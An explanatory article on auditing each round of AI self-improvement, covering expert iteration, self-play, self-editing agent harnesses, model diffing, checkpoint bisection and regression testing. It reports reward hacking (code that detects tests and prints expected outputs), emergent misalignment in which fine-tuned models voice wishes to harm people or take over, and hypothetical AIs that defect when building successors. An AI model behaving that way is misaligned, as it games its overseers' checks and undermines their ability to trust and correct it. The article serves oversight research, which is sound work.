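# Auditing each step of AI self-improvement rather than the finished system

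## How AI systems are improved in rounds

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then usually fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. This changes the weights so that the model behaves more like the examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, which a developer can later load, test and compare with another.

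Developers increasingly improve AI systems in rounds. One version produces answers, practice problems, training text or program code, a procedure selects the useful part, and that part goes into making the next version. Overseers can examine what each round changed, or wait and examine the finished system. Which gives better oversight depends a good deal on what a round consists of.

In a hypothetical example, a company takes a model that writes programs from version 0 to version 50 in 50 rounds. Each round, or step, starts from the version in use (the predecessor) and produces a changed version (the candidate). An acceptance gate, which is a rule, a procedure or sometimes a person, determines whether the candidate replaces the predecessor. Rounds can be of different kinds. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) improved the coding model GLM-4.7-Flash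 with a mixture of ordinary fine-tuning, exercises in repairing faulty C++ code, and reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

### Expert iteration

In expert iteration, a model writes many answers, a check removes the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. For round 1, a company might take 2,000 programming problems, each with its own tests, and have version 0 of its model write 64 programs per problem. The company runs all 128,000 programs against the tests and fine-tunes the model on those that pass. This produces version 1, which writes the programs for round 2. Version 1 will probably solve some problems that version 0 failed in all 64 attempts, so solutions to those problems enter the training data for the first time.

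The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), a paper on game-playing programs. A neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate an expert, which was a slower search through possible moves. The apprentice guided the search, so as it improved, the search found better moves for it to learn from. With language models, sampling many answers and checking them replaces the search. *Echo Chamber* (2025) applied this method to school mathematics, with 64 attempts per problem, but started every fine-tune from the original pretrained weights, so only data passed from round to round. Anyone comparing successive checkpoints from such a design needs to know that the later one was not trained from the earlier one.

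Gains tend to shrink as the rounds go on. In *OptProver* (2026), which applied expert iteration to computer-checked proofs, the first round brought the largest improvement and later rounds added less and less. If the company's 50 steps followed this pattern, most of them would change the scores only a little.

The training signal here comes from the tests, and a person can inspect nearly everything that feeds the step: the problems, the tests, and the programs that passed or failed. But programs that pass may still be wrong. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program should do. They accepted an output only if it compiled, passed its tests and passed review by other language models acting as judges. When they checked by hand 300 problems whose specifications and programs had met these criteria,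 they found errors in 21.

### Self-play

In self-play, the model also sets the problems. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave one model two roles inside copies of real software projects. In one role, the model plants a bug by writing a patch that breaks the code. It also writes a script that runs the tests and a second patch that weakens the tests so that they no longer catch the bug. Automatic checks confirm that the bug is real, for instance by verifying that tests that used to pass now fail. In the other role, the model tries to fix the bug, and it succeeds if the repaired code passes the original tests.

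The reward for planting a bug is highest when the bug is hard but not impossible to repair. If some repair attempts succeed and others fail, the reward is 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share that succeed. This gives 0.64 when a fifth succeed and 0.1 when half do. The reward is −0.8 if all or none of the attempts succeed, and −1 if the bug is invalid. Planting and repairing bugs both update the same weights. The model gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro.

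If some of the company's rounds worked this way, the training signal would still come from running code, and a reviewer could read every planted bug as a patch. Reading the patches can reveal poor training tasks. Wei and colleagues found that, with plain instructions, the bugs shrank to superficial one-line edits that taught the model little. Success rates are harder to interpret. In *CompassPlay* (2026), one model likewise sets and solves coding tasks with shared weights, so the tasks it sets can change even when training rewards only the solving. A rising success rate could therefore mean a better solver or easier problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) warns that a model can also learn to pass tests without solving the underlying task, and that errors can then spread from one round to the next.

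### Fine-tuning on model-written data

Sometimes one version of a model writes, rewrites or filters the text its successor trains on. A chain of models in which each produces training data for the next is called a lineage. Often there is no automatic test between one model and the next, because a program cannot check whether text is "clearer" or "better written", so the process relies on the model's own judgement.

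In a 2023 research agenda on this subject, Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler gave the example of a model that improves its own training text, partly by removing passages it rates as factually implausible. If the model is slightly biased against a group of people, it will tend to keep hostile passages about them and remove favourable ones. The next model trains on the resulting text, becomes more biased, and filters more harshly.

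The same thing could happen to the coding model with a more mundane habit. Suppose version 20 rewrites the company's library of sample programs and makes hiding error messages slightly more common. Version 21's training data then contains more of that habit than version 20's did. A person could inspect the library before and after the rewrite, but any single program might look reasonable, because what changed is the proportion of programs that hide errors.

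### An agent that edits its own harness

A harness is the set of prompts, notes, tools and rules that turns a model into an agent, able to run commands and work through long tasks. A round of improvement can change the harness without changing the model's weights. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents improve their own harnesses in three stages. First, the agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system groups its failures by cause. The same model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one cause. Finally, the system reruns the tasks with each edit in place. The model has seen the records from some of these tasks but not from a held-out set. The system accepts an edit only if the pass rate rises on at least one of these two groups and falls on neither.

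On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, all three models in the study passed more of the held-out tasks afterwards. MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9%, GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%. These figures probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because the edits to keep were chosen partly by results on the same held-out tasks.

Each proposal came with a written record of the failure it targeted, the part of the harness it changed, its expected effect and what it might break. A reviewer of such a round in the company's project would be able to read a few changed lines and the reason given for them, though the same model wrote both. Changes to weights are harder to read. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) order changes by depth, from notes and tools through the agent's control structure to the weights, and observe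 that deeper changes can influence more decisions but are harder to attribute or reverse.

Designs vary in what the agent can edit as well as in depth. Some limit edits to the task harness, while others, as *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) explains, let the agent rewrite the optimiser that produces the edits. Rewriting the optimiser changes how all later steps are produced.

### Step audit, final audit and monitoring

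In round 31, for example, a step audit would examine how the candidate differs from version 30. The auditor might read a sample of the new training programs, list the tasks that version 30 solved but the candidate fails, compare their answers to the same requests, or look for differences in their internal activity. A clean result shows only that the auditor found nothing worse than in version 30, so its value depends on how well people already know version 30.

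A final audit examines version 50 exactly as it would if that version had come out of one long training run. The auditor looks for security holes in its code, tries to provoke misconduct and probes its internals. This can be thorough, and it requires one examination instead of 50, but it leaves out the model's history, which sometimes changes what a result means. Mishra and colleagues tested their models on 26 coding tasks and disclosed that the best configuration's evaluation included six tasks also used in training. Someone with only the finished model and its scores would have had no reason to discount those scores.

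Monitoring differs from both in that it tracks what a version does in use, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. A monitor might stop version 31 from deleting a customer's database, which may matter more at that moment than any audit. But monitoring covers only single actions in situations that happen to arise, and it does not establish whether round 31 created the tendency to take such actions or version 0 already had it.

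### Where the question came from

Programmers have long reviewed changes to a large program by reading the diff, a list of the lines added and removed, rather than rereading the whole program. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) suggest that one might review a model's safety in a similar way, by looking at how it has changed from a version already in use. They trace the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and to a talk that Chris Olah, who led the team, gave at a safety workshop in Iceland in 2019. It is called model diffing, a term that covers any method of searching for differences between two models, in behaviour or in internal activity. The parallel with software is imperfect because a fine-tune may shift billions of numbers by small amounts, and nobody can read those changes the way a programmer reads a diff.

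In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) presents his own interpretation of Olah's views, which includes two compatible kinds of audit. Much of the account concerns a check before deployment, in which developers examine what the model has learned and, if they find something dangerous, discard the model and try again. Hubinger adds that they would ideally find problems earlier, through continuing audits as they build more capable systems, and that model diffing could let an overseer track how a model changes during training.

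Pope, Dudney and Engeler applied the idea to AIs that improve AIs. They separated changes to training algorithms, such as the model's architecture or optimiser, from changes to training data, and tentatively judged data changes riskier, mainly because a model gets most of its behaviour from its data, while a new architecture seldom favours one set of values over another. They also expected existing safety training to keep working when the algorithm changes, perhaps after some tedious tuning. They noted that language models were already good at sorting and rewriting data but far from human level at AI research.

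One proposed way to find unplanned changes between a fine-tuned model and its precursor is to collect text from both, group it by theme and see which themes come mostly from one of them. If 90% of the texts in a group of kind remarks about geese came from the fine-tuned model, the training may have made it more likely to speak kindly of geese. This approach matters because an ordinary test measures only what its designer thought to ask about.

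### Why the question is pressing in 2026

The point about research ability is now the most outdated. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. A standing test of work on algorithms, but not on data, asks a model to speed up the training code of a small AI model. Claude went from roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

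Claude agents also worked on an open problem in safety research, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers had recovered about 23% in a week. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

Human code review has not kept pace, and Anthropic describes it as a new bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. A retrospective test found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic therefore still checks each change, at least for code, with AI doing part of the checking.

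None of this amounts to a system that designs its successor alone. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies have not established unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Anthropic says that full self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. But Jack Clark, who co-wrote its essay, told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that organisations, and eventually societies, need tools to verify that AI systems' work is correct and matches human intentions.

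The essay's most serious warning is about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Today's models rarely do this. But if models build their successors, Anthropic warns, the rare cases could compound, becoming more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. Anthropic presents this as one possibility and has not measured it. Another possibility is that the models turn out to be aligned well enough to find solutions that people have missed. Anthropic also concedes that people may fail to build the tools they need to tell which of these is happening.

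## The case for auditing steps, and when a step is small

Olah, Hubinger and Pope all recommend following how a model changes, but they leave much of the argument for doing so implicit. Spelled out, it rests on four premises:

- The starting version is trustworthy.
- Each step changes little.
- Auditors can find what a step changed and judge it.
- Acceptable steps add up to an acceptable system.

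If all four premises hold, overseers only have to determine in each round whether that round made the model less safe, which is easier than judging version 50 by examining everything it might do. The premises also depend on one another. Auditors can tolerate a large change if they can find everything in it, but even a small change could be unsafe if their tools are too coarse to detect it. *Delta-Crosscoder*, a study of model diffing, offers some encouraging evidence that small changes can be detected. It reports that narrow fine-tuning leaves distinctive shifts in a model's internal activity, which researchers can recover.

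### An argument by induction

The argument has the form of a proof by induction. To prove that every whole number has some property, a mathematician shows that 0 has it, and that whenever *n* has it, *n* + 1 has it too. Here, version 0 is the trustworthy starting system, and each audit checks whether the step from version *n* to version *n* + 1 preserves that trustworthiness.

The usefulness of the induction depends on which property it carries from one version to the next. Closeness to the previous version is not enough, because it only compares two versions, and both can be bad. Being within a distance *d* of version 0 does not work either, because the steps do not preserve it. If each version is within *d* of the one before, version 2 may be 2*d* from version 0. After 50 steps, the only guarantee is that the latest version is within 50*d* of version 0.

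Suppose that version 0 of the company's coding model hides error messages in 1% of the programs it writes, and that the acceptance gate rejects any candidate whose rate is at least 0.5 percentage points higher than its predecessor's. Each new version could raise the rate by 0.4 points and still pass. Version 20 would then hide error messages in 9% of its programs, even though every version had passed its audit.

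Now suppose the gate applies a fixed condition, C, that the model hides errors in at most 2% of its programs. Versions 1 and 2 pass at 1.4% and 1.8%, and the gate stops the next candidate at 2.2%. Induction does show that every accepted version satisfies C, however many steps came before, because the gate holds every candidate to the same standard.

Even with a fixed condition C, auditing each step differs from running a final audit 50 times, because the predecessor shortens each search. If version 30 satisfied C, and the auditors know everything that round 31 changed, they only need to ask whether those changes could break C. Small steps and visible changes make each step of the induction easier to check, but the property carried from one version to the next is C. However, the conditions people can measure, such as a rate of hidden errors, are narrow, while the ones they most want, such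 as "does not deceive its users", are hard to test on any version.

C has to be more demanding still if the versions build or judge one another. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* considers an AI that decides to carry out its six-month tasks safely and to defect once it has the job of creating its successor. Audits of its ordinary work would find nothing wrong. For the induction to work, C would have to be roughly "behaves acceptably, and builds and judges successors so that they satisfy C as well". That is a legitimate definition, but observing a version's everyday behaviour does not test the second half. Pope, Dudney and Engeler similarly distinguish satisfying people's preferences in a single interaction from staying stable over many rounds of training. They note that current models often get no feedback that would encourage such stability.

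### Iterated distillation and amplification

The best-known plan for building AI by an induction of this kind is Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification. It addresses tasks that are too complex for a person to demonstrate or to grade, such as managing the security of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the procedure for answering questions. A person, H, works with several copies of the current model, X. H breaks a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and H combines the results. This team is the amplified system. Then comes distillation, in which X trains to give the team's answers directly, without the team. The new X is a little better than the old one, H works with copies of it, and the cycle repeats:

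X(*n* + 1) = Distill(Amplify(H, X(*n*)))

The procedure resembles expert iteration, except that no outside test identifies the right answers. The goal comes only from how H divides questions and combines the replies. The result is safe only if both steps preserve alignment, meaning that a person with aligned assistants forms an aligned team, and a model that imitates the team doesn't pick up anything new.

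The 2018 experiments covered five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as fast as it did from the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. So ability can grow along such a chain without correct answers to train on. But a hand-written algorithm replaced the person, and the tasks involved no values that a step could have damaged, so the experiments didn't test whether alignment survives the steps.

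Much of the later criticism concerns the two operations. Pieces of work that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable result. If a thousand assistants each do one small piece of a calculation without knowing what the total is for, none of them is able to object to it. Imitation is also never exact, and a copy may differ from the original in ways people cannot detect. Another objection is that a model may behave well only because it lacks the knowledge or power to do otherwise, in which case its good behaviour gives little reason to expect the same of a stronger successor. Christiano responded by including the preservation of alignment in the definition of alignment, much as in the longer version of C above, and by relying on small gaps in ability. If ability rises gradually, the most capable trusted system is never far behind the one in training.

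Hubinger discussed the imitation-based version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The theoretical limit of this version is an enormous tree of people consulting one another, and whether that tree is aligned probably depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still listed methods that keep a model aligned through these steps as a research direction.

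A more recent version of the idea relies on improvement from one AI to the next instead of exact preservation. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing over nearly all safety work, including the alignment of successors, to AIs. The hope is that the first AIs to receive this responsibility will start in a "Basin of Good Deference", where they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, and early imperfections shrink. The author is fairly confident that something like this exists, but finds it unclear how it works and how hard it is to reach. The post also mostly assumes that people have separately ruled out scheming, in which the first AIs secretly work against their overseers.

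The basin idea comes from earlier writing on corrigibility, a system's willingness to accept correction. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that, in the original conception, nothing draws a system towards corrigibility itself, and corrigibility only gives engineers the chance to keep improving the system's other properties. If that is right, damage to corrigibility at one step will not repair itself later, so auditors have a strong reason to check for it at every step.

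### Tracing and undoing faults

A record of the steps has practical uses, such as attribution, even if the induction fails. Suppose customers complain that version 50 hides error messages. A company that has only version 50 must search 50 rounds of data, tests and code for the cause. If it knows that the habit first appeared in version 31, it can examine that round alone. It can then run round 31 again without the suspect training programs and see whether the habit disappears. The rerun is needed because a round often changes several things at once, and the change that looks most suspicious may not be the cause.

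The company can also roll back to version 30, which loses only one round of improvement if it notices the problem in round 31. If it doesn't notice until version 50, it also loses the 19 later rounds. It may not be able to rerun those rounds safely, because versions 31 to 49 wrote the training programs for them, and those programs may contain the bad habit.

If nobody knows which step introduced the fault, the company can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible steps. Suppose it has saved 64 checkpoints, one after each step. It knows that the starting version was free of the fault and that checkpoint 64 has it. It tests checkpoint 32. If the fault is there, it entered in steps 1 to 32; if not, it entered in steps 33 to 64. A second test, at checkpoint 16 or 48, leaves 16 possible steps, and the next four leave 8, 4, 2 and 1. This takes six audits, whereas testing the checkpoints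 in order could take 63. Programmers use the same search to find which change to a program introduced a bug.

Each of those six audits tests a single checkpoint for a known fault, and none compares a candidate with its predecessor. Halving is therefore a good reason to save checkpoints but a weaker reason to audit every step as it happens. A company could skip the step audits, run a thorough final audit, and trace any faults it found back through the saved checkpoints.

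Halving can also fail, most obviously when a fault comes and goes. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. After matching the lengths of the safe and risky answers, they found that the model could become misaligned, recover and become misaligned again. If a fault like that were present in checkpoints 10 to 20 and returned at 45, the first test, at checkpoint 32, would not detect it. The search would end at step 45 and miss the original cause.

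Unreliable tests are another problem, because one wrong result makes the search discard the half that contains the faulty step. If each test is right 95% of the time, all six are right only about 74% of the time. If a fault appears in only 1% of answers, a test of 50 answers misses it about three times in five. Sometimes no single step is responsible. A habit may grow a little in every round, in which case the search returns whichever step crossed the tester's threshold. Two changes may also be harmless alone but cause trouble together, and then the search identifies only the later one.

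### How far to trust the starting version

Both the induction and the search need a sound starting version, and it is hard to establish that a version is sound. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, doubts that present evidence can confidently rule out misalignment even in current models. A starting version may also behave well and still contain dispositions that a small amount of later training brings out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before fine-tuning them on narrow data. They could use the recordings to predict how well aligned the answers to those questions would be after fine-tuning. At least part of what the fine-tuning brought out therefore depended on the original model, and auditors who looked only for differences between versions could easily blame the training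 data for all of it.

One response is to start from a weaker model. Redwood Research recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because less capable models are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. In a chain of improvements, however, starting with a weaker model leaves a larger gap between the version people trust and the version they want, so the chain needs more steps or larger ones.

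### Three ways to measure a step

"Each step changes little" means nothing definite until someone says how to measure change. Three measures are in use, and they often disagree.

The distance in weights compares the numbers inside the two models. If *w*ᵢ is a weight in the predecessor and *w*ᵢ′ is the same weight in the candidate, a common measure is √Σ(*w*ᵢ′ − *w*ᵢ)². An auditor can calculate it without running either model. But it is zero when only the harness changes, however much that changes what the agent can do.

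The divergence between output distributions compares what the two models are likely to write. For a given request, the predecessor gives each possible answer *y* some probability *p*(*y*), and the candidate gives it *q*(*y*). The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence,

D(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) ln(*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*)),

which the auditor averages over many requests. It is zero when the two models have the same probabilities, and it becomes large when the candidate rarely gives answers that the predecessor often gave. Swapping *p* and *q* generally gives a different number.

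The third measure is the change in how often the candidate does something people care about, in situations they have chosen. This is the measure overseers ultimately want, and the only one of the three that requires them to decide in advance what to look for.

The last two can differ widely. Suppose a candidate hides errors in 2% of its programs, while its predecessor did so in 1%. If we count only whether a program hides errors, the divergence is about 0.003. Suppose also that the predecessor opened 90% of its replies with "Certainly" and 10% with "Sure", and the candidate uses each half the time. That harmless change has a divergence of about 0.37, more than a hundred times as large, so an auditor who ranked changes by divergence would investigate it before the increase in hidden errors.

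Experiments on forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning a new one, show a similar mismatch between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. Measures of weight change accounted for only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and some small changes did harm while some large ones did not. The KL divergence from the original network, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96%. It accounted for 71% in language models with 3 billion weights that were learning mathematics, science or tool use.

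Even the number of changed weights can be a misleading measure of a step's size. Other researchers had observed that reinforcement learning changes few of a model's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to a low-precision number format that rounds very small changes away. When they repeated the training with more precise numbers, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer limited to a few weights.

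Their results also suggest that expert iteration takes fairly small steps, as measured by divergence. In their comparison, training a model only on its own correct answers moved it much less than fine-tuning it on answers from elsewhere. They prove that discarding a model's wrong answers yields the distribution closest to the original model's, in KL divergence, that is always right. Its divergence from the original is −ln *s*, where *s* is the model's success rate on the problem. That is 0.7 for a problem the model solves half the time, and 4.2 for one it solves once in 64 attempts. Expert iteration therefore moves the model furthest on the hard problems it is meant to help the model solve.

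A small divergence guarantees a small change in behaviour only in a limited sense. *TMS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, proves a bound for any score between 0 and 1. The average score on a fixed set of requests cannot change by more than the average of √(2D), where D is the divergence for each request, calculated with the candidate's probabilities in the place of *p*. The score can move by at most 10 percentage points if D is 0.005, but by any amount if D is 0.5. A tighter form of the inequality halves these limits. Divergence adds up over the length of an answer, so 0.001 per word over a 500-word program comes to 0.5.

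The bound also applies only to an average over the chosen requests. For example, one request might make up one in 10,000 of them, and the predecessor might leak a password in one of every 22,000 replies to it. If the candidate leaks the password every time, the divergence for that request is 10, but it adds only 0.001 to the average.

Outside the original experiments, the link between divergence and forgetting looks less dependable. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it in two language models of 7 to 8 billion weights. More divergence went with moderately more forgetting on one set of training data, but often with less forgetting on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation rested on only six data points, so the results are more a reason for caution than a refutation.

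### Narrow training, broad change

The best-known example of a step that looks small and has large effects is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then answered unrelated questions by expressing a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

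The size of the change depended on how the questions were chosen. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

If this had been round 31 of the company's project, an auditor who read the training data would have seen some careless programs and naturally predicted a model that writes careless programs. The data contained nothing about violence or power, so a step audit confined to coding would have missed the worst of the change.

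Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, violence and self-preservation, and had each model complete every sentence three times. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Each model trained on insecure code had a twin trained the same way on secure code, and they measured emergent misalignment as the difference between the twins' scores. Comparing twins excludes the general degradation that any fine-tuning can cause. It also shows why the amount of training is a poor guide to the size of a step, since both twins got the same amount.

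GPT-4o again became misaligned. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both of their two runs. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below its twin, and Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below its own. Three more became misaligned in one of two runs. The effect was stronger in larger models (a correlation of 0.67). Models that were initially better aligned also lost more, though Schreiber and Goldstein caution that this may only reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning. All these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, in which the effect could be larger or smaller.

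The company's coding model could plausibly run into this problem even if its data contained no insecure code. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for example with a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results. If the tests are weak, expert iteration trains the model on such programs. Taylor and colleagues (2025), cited by Schreiber and Goldstein, found that training on reward hacks in harmless tasks can also produce broad misalignment, although the effect was weak or absent in two of the smaller models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported misalignment from reward hacking in production training.

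### Sudden change and finer checkpoints

Several studies have asked whether misalignment of this kind arrives gradually or all at once. Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition while fine-tuning a model through a very small add-on to its weights. Arnold and Lörch (2025) split the process into phases and found that changes of style and persona peaked first, while alignment deteriorated last. They estimated that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour, so a measure of overall change would mostly have reflected other changes.

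Rao and colleagues are more sceptical. They reproduced the misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, but did not find the internal sign of a sudden transition. The movement of the weights spiked once, about 200 updates into training (an update is a small adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers. Elsewhere the movement oscillated, whether the model was getting better or worse.

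Part of the apparent suddenness may come from the scoring. Rao and colleagues, following Turner and colleagues, counted a coherent answer as misaligned if an AI judge rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. If the score of a model's typical answer falls steadily from 45 to 25, the count stays near zero for most of the decline and then rises sharply. But whether the change is gradual within a training run may not matter much for overseeing rounds. The runs in Schreiber and Goldstein's study lasted about 40 updates, which would all fit inside one round, so a company that compares only version 30 with version 31 would see the whole change at once.

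The obvious response is to check more often. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run and searched for the last one that was no worse than its twin. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, alignment held steady until update 8, after roughly 1,000 examples, and then fell sharply. The model had already learned 93% of the task by update 8. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last clean checkpoint came between updates 8 and 36, when the model had learned 93% of the task on average. A run that looked like a single bad step was a useful step followed by a harmful one, and a developer could keep the useful one.

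Developers who cannot save checkpoints can make the step smaller instead. For GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to 3% of its default. The gap between the twins shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the task.

Auditing more often requires many more completions. Each checkpoint in the study required 720 scored completions, plus another 720 from the twin. At eight checkpoints per round, the company's 50 rounds would need 576,000 completions, compared with 36,000 for testing each new version once without a twin. More frequent checkpoints also make the difference between consecutive checkpoints smaller. The number of completions needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting an eighth of a change takes about 64 times as many completions as detecting all of it. The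 company can avoid this by comparing every checkpoint with the version from the start of the round, or with a twin, so that the difference builds up until it is large enough to detect.

Sometimes no checkpoint is worth keeping. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after making 39% of their progress on the task, and none had a checkpoint that was still aligned and retained 90% of that progress. In one run on insecure code, Llama-3.1-70B became less truthful before it had made any measurable progress. In such cases, finer checkpoints would still help the developer detect the problem, but the only fix would be to reject the step.

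A checkpoint may also look cleaner than it is. Schreiber and Goldstein tried prompts designed to provoke misconduct on models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its twin. Qwen3-235B behaved much like the version that had completed the harmful training, so its change had probably begun before it showed up on the ordinary test.

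## Comparing how two versions behave

An auditor who has both version 30 and the candidate for version 31 can give them the same requests and compare their answers, even without seeing inside either model. The differences the auditor finds depend on the requests and on what the auditor looks for in the answers. Regression tests require someone to specify the correct outcome of each case in advance. Statistical shift tests need only a behaviour to measure, such as rudeness. Open-ended searches start without a list of behaviours and use a language model to look for differences.

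### Regression tests

A regression is something that the predecessor did correctly and the candidate does not. To catch regressions, programmers keep a fixed set of test cases and run all of them after every change. Suppose the company has 100 programming tasks, with these results:

| | Candidate solves it | Candidate fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 30 solves it | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Version 30 fails it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
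| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The candidate scores 84 to version 30's 80, but it fails six tasks that version 30 solved. The scores alone are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 16 such failures. If one of the six tasks involves checking passwords, the company may prefer to keep version 30.

Language models complicate the comparison because they can answer the same request differently each time. If both versions solve every task 90% of the time, a single run of each will show about nine regressions per 100 tasks (0.9 × 0.1), although nothing has changed. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) therefore had each model write ten programs per task. Their tool compares a model in use with a possible replacement by running each program's tests, counting problems such as syntax errors and duplicated code, and measuring the speed and memory use of the correct programs.

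The tests covered 164 algorithm problems and 1,140 tasks that were more practical, all in Python. On the algorithm problems, a version of CodeLlama fine-tuned on exercises in another language, Kotlin, wrote slightly fewer incorrect programs than the original but made 13 more syntax errors per 100 tasks. GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5-turbo on the algorithm problems but worse on the practical tasks, where it left out 52 more imports or declarations per 100 tasks. GPT-4o-mini's code was correct slightly more often than GPT-4o's, but it ran significantly slower on 80% of the algorithm problems. These models are old, but the results show how easily one quality can improve while another gets worse.

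To run all of ReCatcher's tasks, the company would have to generate only 13,040 programs per round, because it could store version 30's programs from the previous round. That is affordable and needs no human reviewers. But none of the standard checks detects hidden error messages. Users can add a check that counts them, but only if somebody thought of it.

Testers can extend a test suite with little effort by altering the cases they already have, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, adding spaces or a typing error to a film review should not change whether a model classifies the review as favourable. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) applies this method to successive versions of text classifiers. Its tool compares two versions only on examples that both classify correctly before alteration. It flags a regression if the alterations change the new version's classifications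 noticeably more often than the old version's.

The experiment compared four versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on nine sets of tests. Three updates connected the versions: retraining, distillation into a smaller model, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. The resulting 27 reports flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under the tool's rules. Distillation caused the most and quantisation only one. All 16 involved surface changes such as spaces, capitals and typing errors.

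In one case, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the share of examples whose classification stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%. The earlier version was weak, so this case is better evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions than of how often they do.

Much larger models regress too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares how successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama grade, from 0 to 3, how well a passage answers a search query. Every version received the same instructions, and the paper counts a regression whenever the older version matched the human grade exactly and the newer one did not.

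Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the share of correct grades rose from about 23% to between 36% and 41%, depending on the dataset, yet 6.7% of the query–passage pairs regressed. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, 2.3% did. The worst update in the GPT family was from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, at 28%, which is nearly half of the grades that GPT-4o Mini had got right. (The paper sometimes describes these rates as shares of the older version's correct grades, but they fit its overall scores only as shares of all pairs.)

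The size of a regression also depended on the instructions. When the models graded passages by rating how well each passage answered a list of questions, the move to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions in 11.5% of pairs, and the overall score rose. An auditor who tests a new model with one harness therefore cannot assume the result holds with a different harness.

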